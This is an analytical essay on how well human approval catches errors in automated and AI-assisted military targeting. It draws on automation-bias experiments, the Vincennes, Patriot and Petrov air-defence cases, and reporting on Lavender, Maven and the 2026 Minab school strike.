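A second set of experts did slightly better at spotting errors but often failed to act on them. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI that assesses teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the errors that researchers planted in the AI's ratings, and with 10 per cent of its correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the largest errors but only 29 per cent of the smallest. However, they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

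Omissions are harder to study, and the aircraft experiments couldn't measure them because participants always had to answer before receiving advice. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and found that physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them. The physicians missed omissions about as often as incorrect statements. An officer with a list of targets may do worse, because she never sees what the software rejected.

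In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong unrealistically often. It erred about half the time in the aircraft and drone tasks, and in 30 per cent of the later mammograms. This could bias the results in either direction, by putting people on their guard or, if nobody tells them the answers, by giving them more chances to go wrong. A trial with a more realistic error rate had more encouraging results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 cases that pathologists assessed with its help, or 2.3 per cent. Only 12 cases met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. But pathologists can examine the tissue themselves and have years of practice at it. An army shouldn't expect the same result if it gives its analysts neither advantage.

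### Does training help?

General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough for people to catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then diagnosed six fictional patients. Half the physicians could consult ordinary ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

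The physicians with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment. They didn't have to look at the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants did. So making AI advice optional isn't a sufficient safeguard, at least when the advice is usually good enough to be tempting.

The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. No group worked without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. In the West Point study, the cadets did better than people without their training, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, unlike the trial's physicians, who were comparable. To measure the effect of a course, an army could randomly choose half of a class to take it first, then test everyone on the same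 mixture of right and wrong recommendations before the other half takes it.

The evidence for training people in the task itself is somewhat better. The experienced radiologists resisted bad advice more often than the beginners did, and people who did well at identifying aircraft relied less on the AI. Neither comparison was randomised, so more capable people may have been more independent anyway. Still, both findings fit Bainbridge's warning about lost skills and suggest that courses about AI shouldn't replace practice in identifying targets.

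### Confidence ratings and supporting evidence

A machine could help its reviewer by flagging the recommendations most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians, again using six cases with errors in three. Half the physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. This second group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

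That is a useful gain, though the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light's colour came from the average assessment of three other AI models, so people were not finding the errors unaided. Such a light could help a targeting officer too, but less so if every model relied on the same mistaken intelligence or misidentified the same decoy. The meta-analysis of human-AI teams found no general benefit from showing an AI's confidence, so the benefit probably depends heavily on what people see and how well it tracks real errors.

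Sources that seem to support an AI's answer can make people more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. In the study of skin diseases, the physicians judged whether each source that the AI cited supported its answer. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they adopted the AI's 76.9 per cent of the time if at least one source seemed to support it and 34 per cent if none did. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 34.8 per cent of the time if at least one source seemed to support the AI's and 92 per cent if none did.

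These last two figures come from only 25 and 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so some answers may have been more persuasive for other reasons. But the pattern suggests why explanations often fail to improve a team's average. Plausible explanations persuade people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Showing an officer the evidence behind a target therefore helps only if that evidence looks weaker when the target is wrong.

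### The effort of saying no

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gases. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt or garbled figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. One suggestion was correct for a technical reason, and only 21 per cent of participants recognised it as correct.

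A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends on the type of error. An officer may reliably notice coordinates that fall in the sea and still miss a mistaken inference about who lives in a house. If an army tests her with obvious errors, it will overestimate *c*.

Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. As expected, they rejected fewer suggestions than the other participants and accepted more wrong ones. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, the requirement made no difference to accuracy.

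That looks harmless for checking emissions, but it would be a bad trade-off for reviewing strikes, where accepting a wrong recommendation is much worse than rejecting a right one. An officer who must write a report each time she rejects a target is in a similar position to the people who had to type. An army could remove this incentive to approve by requiring the same amount of writing for an approval. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging an error doesn't create more work for the person who finds it.

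A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy, though it was only 75 pence. It also made little difference whether the machine's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, so a few early mistakes didn't make people more wary of later suggestions.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. The West Point cadets tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans on balance, and were more sceptical of this than the public. But four of the seven suggestions that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, and suspicion helps when most of the advice is bad. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, so they might do worse than everyone else with a machine that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. These results are therefore not enough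 to conclude that armies should choose sceptics as reviewers. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the AI helped or hindered people overall.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Several researchers favour designs that make people think for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such designs reduced overreliance on AI. They suggest having users deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or having the AI give advice only on request. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to verify the machine's output independently.

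Answering before seeing the machine's advice offers limited protection by itself. The drone operators, the physicians answering questions about skin diseases and the people identifying aircraft all did this, and many still gave up right answers. Independent judgement seems to help most when the person has independent evidence, such as a clear view of the aircraft, and enough skill to interpret it.

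Recording officers' first answers during exercises also lets their commander calculate *c* and *a* separately for each kind of error and decide which recommendations are worth reviewing. The exercises have to give officers a realistic amount of time, since someone who can check a building carefully in ten minutes may catch no errors in twenty seconds.

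## Does combat leave time for human judgement? Evidence from air defence and missile warning

Air-defence crews rarely have ten minutes to check information, and they have worked with automation longer than almost anyone else in the armed forces. In the late 1950s, the American SAGE network combined reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States and showed its operators which defences could intercept each aircraft, according to CNAS (2021). The operators then gave the orders. Later, the network could also send updates directly to the weapons without a person relaying them. The Navy began developing a smaller system for its ships in 1956.

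Most of the decades since then were uneventful. The public's knowledge comes largely from the few occasions when something went badly wrong or nearly did.

### A few seconds at the gun

The Phalanx is a fast-firing gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. One of its radars searches for targets. Another tracks both the missile and the gun's shells, and a computer corrects the aim to bring the two together. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* describes C-RAM, the gun that protects bases from rockets and mortars, as the Army's comparable system. C-RAM's shells explode in the air if they miss, so that they don't fall on people living near the base.

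A Phalanx can hit a missile only in roughly the last mile of its flight. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a mile in about five seconds, and one at twice the speed of sound takes little more than two. That gives an operator time to press a button but not to investigate. Rockets and mortar shells may fly for longer, but the American campaign group ARI notes that C-RAM still intercepts them within seconds of detection. ARI wants humans to have at least five seconds to review decisions to use lethal force against people or vehicles. It exempts C-RAM because the time limit is physical and the gun shoots at projectiles.

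Scharre treats C-RAM as a model centaur because an operator must approve each shot. He would copy this wherever possible, though he accepts that faster combat may require more weapons with a human on the loop. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the Phalanx, like C-RAM, is really a minotaur, but they give no figures on how often operators refuse to approve a shot. In the US Army War College conversation, Sparrow said of air combat that "it will be a brave human being that overrides the machine".

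An operator can do much of her thinking before the final seconds that this dispute is about. If she knows that a helicopter is due back from the north at ten past nine, she needs only a moment to refuse a shot in that direction. An operator who hasn't been told about the helicopter can do little in the same time except agree with the computer. Crews at different bases could therefore use the same gun and still differ in whether they work as centaurs or minotaurs, depending on what they were told beforehand.

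### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting small Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis system combined a powerful radar with computers that tracked aircraft and directed missiles. It recorded its data on tape, so the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare it with what the crew reported and remembered.

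| Time before firing | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 minutes | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian identification code | Unknown, assumed to be an enemy |
| About 4 minutes | 34 miles away, climbing past 6,000 feet, civilian code only | An operator read a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and a colleague labelled the aircraft an F-14 |
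| About 3 minutes | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet and climbing | The ship reported an F-14 and planned to fire at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
| About 2 minutes | 20 miles away, at about 10,000 feet and climbing | The captain held fire; some operators thought the aircraft had begun to descend |
| Under 1 minute | 12 miles away, above 12,000 feet and climbing | An operator repeatedly called out that it was descending |
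| Firing | 10 miles away, at 12,950 feet and 385 knots | Several people later remembered it at about 7,800 feet |

Captain William Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. A gun battle took up most of his attention during that time, and General George Crist, head of US Central Command, put his real decision time at less than a minute.

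The crew's first mistake was to attribute a genuine military code to the airliner. The operator who saw the code was using a separate device that had to be set by hand to a particular distance. He had set it for the area around Bandar Abbas and apparently didn't adjust it as the airliner flew away, so it may have picked up a fighter on the ground.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject or misread data that doesn't fit. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, points to a mix-up over track numbers. The airliner's number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer had reassigned the old number to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The tapes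 fit this account. They show an operator briefly looking up track 4474 when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots.

Rogers's adviser on air threats could have caught the mistake by glancing at the small readout on his console. The large screens he and Rogers were watching didn't show altitude. The adviser told investigators he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. A glance takes about a second, and the aircraft had been on the ship's radar for seven minutes, so time pressure only partly explains the mistake, and limited attention explains more of it.

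According to the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, Aegis correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian code but couldn't identify types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that identifying them was a job for people. This is weaker than Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis never classified it as an airliner, so the crew had no such classification to overrule. A rule that human and machine must agree before an attack would have stopped the shot only if someone had programmed Aegis to reject climbing aircraft with civilian codes as targets. That setting would have carried its own risks, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and air routes.

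Senior officers disagreed about whether accurate information would have saved the airliner. The inquiry thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data, and Crist thought the last false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that altitude would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was approaching during a battle and ignoring radio warnings. But its silence was weak evidence of hostile intent, because some of the warnings went out on a military frequency and were addressed to an "Iranian fighter". Cox notes that none went out on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilot was busy using.

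The frigate *Sides* was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft with less advanced equipment. Its captain, David Carlson, heard the *Vincennes* crew call it an F-14, but the aircraft was climbing steadily and he saw no sign of fighter radar, so he correctly judged that it was an airliner. He had an easier task, because the aircraft wasn't flying towards his ship and he wasn't in a gun battle. But he trusted the other ship's system too much. According to Cox, he didn't pass on his judgement because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture.

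Rogers also created part of the time pressure himself by following the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after one of them fired towards his helicopter. The Pentagon initially removed this from the public version of the inquiry, which is a reason not to rely on official accounts alone.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, the Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic mode with the operator in the loop and an automatic mode with the operator on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no airliners or friendly jets to hit. Patriot defends lower, far more crowded airspace. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic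 mode, but relied on it heavily after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft sent no signal identifying it as friendly, probably because its transponder had failed. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them, and according to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

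Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters believed the missile was real and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a possible shot, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile when it switched on its seeker, and it hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

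The standby order had in effect put a human in the loop, and the order to make ready put him on the loop without his realising it; he had expected to make one more decision. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew even knew they had shot at an aircraft.

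Accounts differ on how much control people had. CNAS (2026) describes humans as in the loop in both cases, while Hawley says the battery in the F/A-18 case was in automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents an operator using semi-automatic mode confirmed a wrongly identified target. Sparrow and Henschke could cite such a case as effectively a minotaur. Hawley similarly argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

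After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more missiles. Commanders had gone from trusting the machine too much to hardly using it, which made pilots safer but could have left people on the ground less protected from missiles.

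### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

Patriot and Aegis offer similar levels of automation for identifying targets and firing. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army's organisation favoured the machine, while the Navy's favoured the human.

Patriot and Aegis differed most clearly in their default setting. In a 2002 manual, the Army told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode because ballistic missiles leave so little time. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar track, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis ran automatically.

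Training differed too. Reviewers criticised the Army for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement, and Hawley writes that after 1991 it had reduced its crews' training and experience. A Navy manual of 1991 warned sailors that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. But it also said that if time was short and a contact gave no correct response, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a crew that distrusted its equipment could still be quick to shoot. The manual came out three years after the *Vincennes* incident, and it is uncertain how sailors were trained before that.

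The two inquiries give some idea of who could change the level of automation, which Kahn and colleagues don't compare. On the *Vincennes*, the captain decided how his team was organised and turned the firing key himself, after a superior had agreed to the attack. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was broken. The other was in automatic mode, and only the "hold fire" setting kept it from firing by itself. In the Patriot units, the batteries' mode and the launchers' readiness were separate settings, and the officer who ordered the launchers made ready either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. An army could reduce this risk by having one person control both settings, or by showing on every screen what the next order will do.

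The comparison doesn't establish which service had the better policy. The accidents happened 15 years apart, and the Patriot crews were preparing for ballistic missiles, which are much faster than an airliner. The Navy's emphasis on human decisions also didn't prevent the deadliest of the three shootdowns. But the American directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate" human judgement, which leaves much to the people who write manuals and run courses. Hawley says officials considered an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defences met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

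After 2003, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and used cases like the two shootdowns to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer and that crews moved to other jobs before becoming really proficient. He contrasts Patriot crews with those on nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, who stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. A general described the difficulty for Patriot crews as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

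### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. The computer reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported four more. Accounts of what followed rely largely on interviews Petrov gave years later.

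Petrov had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the warning was real. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would need most of that time to decide on a response. His staff couldn't see a launch in the satellite images, and radars on the ground couldn't yet have detected a missile beyond the horizon. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. The radars found no missiles, and investigators concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engine flames.

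Petrov is a good example of Scharre's fail-safe because he knew what an American attack would probably look like, which the computer didn't take into account. But Rogers's crew also asked whether the contact fitted what an enemy would do. They had heard warnings of an attack over the holiday weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. This context made an ordinary airliner look like an attacker. Context helps only if it distinguishes a real attack from a false alarm, and a sea battle doesn't do that, because an airliner can take off during one too.

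Petrov also had more to gain by waiting than Rogers did. Within minutes, ground radars would confirm or contradict the satellites. Rogers believed that each minute brought an attacker five or six miles closer, and he expected no better information before it could hit his ship. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and other officers might have stopped a retaliatory strike even if he had passed on the warning as real, so he may not have prevented a war alone.

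### Why these cases can't give an error rate

The cases show that a few minutes can be enough for good judgement, but seven minutes can be too little. People did best when they had a second source of information that didn't share the first one's faults. A veto helps only if the person holding it knows when the machine will act, and the tactical director didn't. When a Phalanx faces a fast missile, even a well-informed operator has no time to investigate, so any useful judgement has to go into deciding when to switch the gun to automatic.

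A commander cannot learn from this evidence how often human oversight works. Hawley counts the two Patriot shootdowns among 11 engagements, which gives an error rate of 18 per cent for decisions to fire. With so few cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, even if we treat the 11 as a random sample. The rate becomes tiny if we instead divide by every friendly aircraft that Patriot might have shot at, which brings the total to the millions that Scharre mentions, but it then measures how dangerous it was to fly near a Patriot battery.

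The Gulf in 1988 presents the same problem, because nobody counted how often a crew privately mistook an airliner for a fighter and corrected itself in time. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air traffic control centre in a single week that July. In the month before the shootdown, American ships had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. A crew that had learned from those challenges would expect an unidentified aircraft to be military.

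The well-known cases are also a biased sample. A wrongful shootdown leads to an inquiry, but a correct decision not to fire may be recorded only in a log. Petrov's story stayed secret for years, and there may be others like it. Hawley mentions reports of near misses with Patriot in 1991, but they are anecdotes. We also don't know what the machines would have done alone. Aegis in automatic mode might not have fired at Flight 655, or might have fired sooner, depending on the settings its crew had chosen.

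Exercises could supply better figures for air defence too. The *Vincennes* tapes captured many of the crew's button presses, so recording what operators do was possible even in 1988. Hawley reports that tests of new Patriot software still produce incidents like those of 2003, especially when events depart from the script. The Army would need to count those incidents, and also how often crews stopped a mistaken shot or blocked a correct one.

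## Has human approval prevented wrongful strikes? The record of AI-assisted targeting

Staff who plan strikes on buildings usually have more time than air-defence crews. They can collect information about a building for years, and it won't move while someone checks it. Human approval should therefore be most likely to prevent wrongful attacks in strikes like these.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how often human approval prevents wrongful strikes, because neither Israel nor the United States publishes how many recommended targets its officers reject. A strike that an officer rightly stopped usually stays secret. The public record consists mostly of strikes that went ahead, but it also includes an operation that the US military called off late and a count of civilian deaths in Somalia before and after AI came into use there.

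### Lavender in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to find suspected militants in Gaza. The Israeli magazine *+972* published the best-known account in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, using signs such as being in a chat group with a known militant. The army chose a cut-off, and people who scored above it became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point early in the war.

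Before relying on the list, the army had staff check a sample of several hundred names, and about 90 per cent turned out to be militants. Officers told the magazine that after that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating repeats the magazine's description of the officers as a "rubber stamp". At that rate, 20 officers could check all 37,000 names in a little over ten hours.

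That check could catch only one kind of mistake. It might save a woman using a militant's old phone, but not a man who shared a militant's name or a rescue worker whose pattern of calls resembled a militant's. The officers said Lavender made mistakes of this kind. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

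The army rejected the account. It said it didn't use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the *Washington Post* and attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They say this in a footnote without discussing the evidence, so the length of the reviews remains disputed.

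When a commander lowers the cut-off score for a target list, the number of errors can grow faster than the list. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90 and 5 per cent of them are not militants. Lowering the cut-off to 80 adds another 1,000 people, of whom 15 per cent are not militants. The list doubles, but the number of people on it by mistake rises from 50 to 200. An officer who reviews the names afterwards has four times as many errors to find, and the commander may want her to work faster because the list is longer.

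The two explanations call for different remedies. If officers were careless or rushed, the army could give them more time and better information. If commanders had decided that one wrong name in ten was acceptable, a more careful officer would have made a difference only if she had the authority to apply a stricter standard. Both explanations could be true, since a commander who tolerates a high error rate has little reason to give officers time for long reviews.

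*+972* also reported that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes that it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. The army says it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually. If the magazine is right, many civilians died in strikes that hit the person the army meant to kill. A more accurate program or a more careful check of names would not have saved them, because the rules allowed those strikes.

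### What Maven does

The Pentagon began Project Maven, with Google as a partner, to search drone footage with software. Google pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars. Maven's two main parts are computer vision software, which looks for objects such as vehicles in images and video, and the Maven Smart System, which lets staff view these detections on one screen with data from radars, satellites and written reports.

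*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. According to The Decoder, the system included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide on strikes. These accounts are compatible, because somebody still has to approve a suggestion. But a staff that starts the day with 1,000 suggestions is in much the same position as the officer with the list of forty.

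The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do the work of more than 2,000 people with 20. Kahn and colleagues report that the benchmark was the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison doesn't include how many wrong targets either group approved. Some of the 2,000 may have caught mistakes while doing by hand what the software now does, in which case a force that works without them loses those checks.

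Older figures suggest Maven was much worse than people at recognising objects. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, while human analysts identified 84 per cent. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. AI has improved so much since then that these numbers are a poor guide to the system US forces used in 2026. A strike in Syria had also already shown that recognising an object is only part of the problem.

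On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, Shabibi writes, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from work.

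Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The commander had to judge during a raid who was in it and whether it was a threat, although his own observers hadn't been watching it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

The military first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, after attacking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped identify them, according to Airwars. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

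### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Staff had heard that war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. After the first explosion, the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils to the prayer room, and a second missile hit that area. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Earlier official reports gave a total of 168, but an Iranian prosecutor gave 156 in April.

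The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American Tomahawk was aimed at the school, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026). The mistake was therefore in choosing the school as a target, rather than in hitting it while aiming for the base.

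The *New York Times* reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed that label on to Central Command, according to Gizmodo. Bloomberg later reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Nobody has published what that person saw before approving the strike.

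The most detailed account of what went wrong is Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026, which relies on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline goes too far, because the officials described a combination of old intelligence, staff cuts, a very fast campaign and too much reliance on AI, and these failures didn't all contribute in the same way.

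### Outdated data

By early 2016 the school had its own entrances, and by 2017 Google Earth showed an outdoor play area, according to a *Washington Post* analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, Erfan writes. Chennamkulath (2026) also reports, in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, that the targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

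The database error matters most, because the other failures concern chances to catch it. If the database had called the building a school, the building probably wouldn't have been on the list. The error also explains why human approval could fail even if the reviewer was attentive. A recommendation will match the record it came from, so comparing the two won't reveal a mistake in the record. In the model of review, the reviewer's chance of catching this error is close to zero unless she checks another source, such as a recent picture.

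An analyst had caught the error seven years earlier. The case therefore shows that the military had no reliable way to get that correction to the people who approved the strike, not that people can't recognise a school from above.

### Staff cuts

The Pentagon set up a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian deaths. Its teams helped commanders make sure that targets were military, and listed places not to attack, including schools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by 90 per cent, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2026). Erfan writes that Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

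*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports current and former officials as saying that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. The general claim is plausible, but it is less clear that the programme would have saved the school, since the false entry survived all three years of its existence. Perhaps nobody had reason to examine the site until planning for the war began, in which case the teams disappeared just when they would have been most useful.

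### Pace

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Planners had reportedly added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. It is unclear whether the school was one of them. Erfan writes that building and vetting target lists once took hours but now takes minutes.

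This time pressure was different from that in air defence, where a Phalanx crew has seconds to act because a missile is coming. The building in Minab posed no imminent threat, and American leaders chose both the date of the war and the size of the first wave. They had military reasons to strike many targets at once, since they would lose surprise after the first attack and Iran could then move its launchers. But those reasons apply much less to a fixed building, which planners could have left for the second day if they hadn't finished checking it.

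The benefit of this pace is also uncertain. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. A slower campaign might have gone no better, but a commander deciding whether to allow another hour for checks shouldn't assume that the delay would lose the war.

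### Reliance on AI

In March, anonymous officials told the *New York Times* that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike, according to Gizmodo. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly treated the early speculation about AI as mistaken. In September, investigators counted overreliance on AI among the causes. These reports may be compatible, since they may concern different failures. As far as anyone has shown, no AI mistook a school for a base, since the false label was older than the software. The later claim is that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which Maven did not do.

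If that is right, Minab was partly an error of omission, in which people did nothing because the machine gave no alert. Palantir told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That position makes the problem worse, because the staff may have believed the software was doing a check that Palantir says it was never meant to do.

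In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) objects to blaming AI at all. Crootof cites an American strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US military was capable of such mistakes before it relied on AI as heavily as it did in Iran. AI may still have made the mistake in Iran more likely by allowing staff to process so many targets that few people looked at any one of them for long.

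### How long a reviewer has

A rough calculation shows what 1,000 targets a day would mean for the people checking them. Suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours without a break. They have 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, between them, which is 14.4 minutes for each target. The staffing is hypothetical, because the Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed the first day's targets. The table varies the assumptions:

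| Hypothetical reviewers, each working 12 hours | Targets in a day | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| 20 | 433 (13,000 spread over 30 days) | 33 minutes |
| 10 | 1,000 | 7.2 minutes |
| 1 | 1,000 | 43 seconds |

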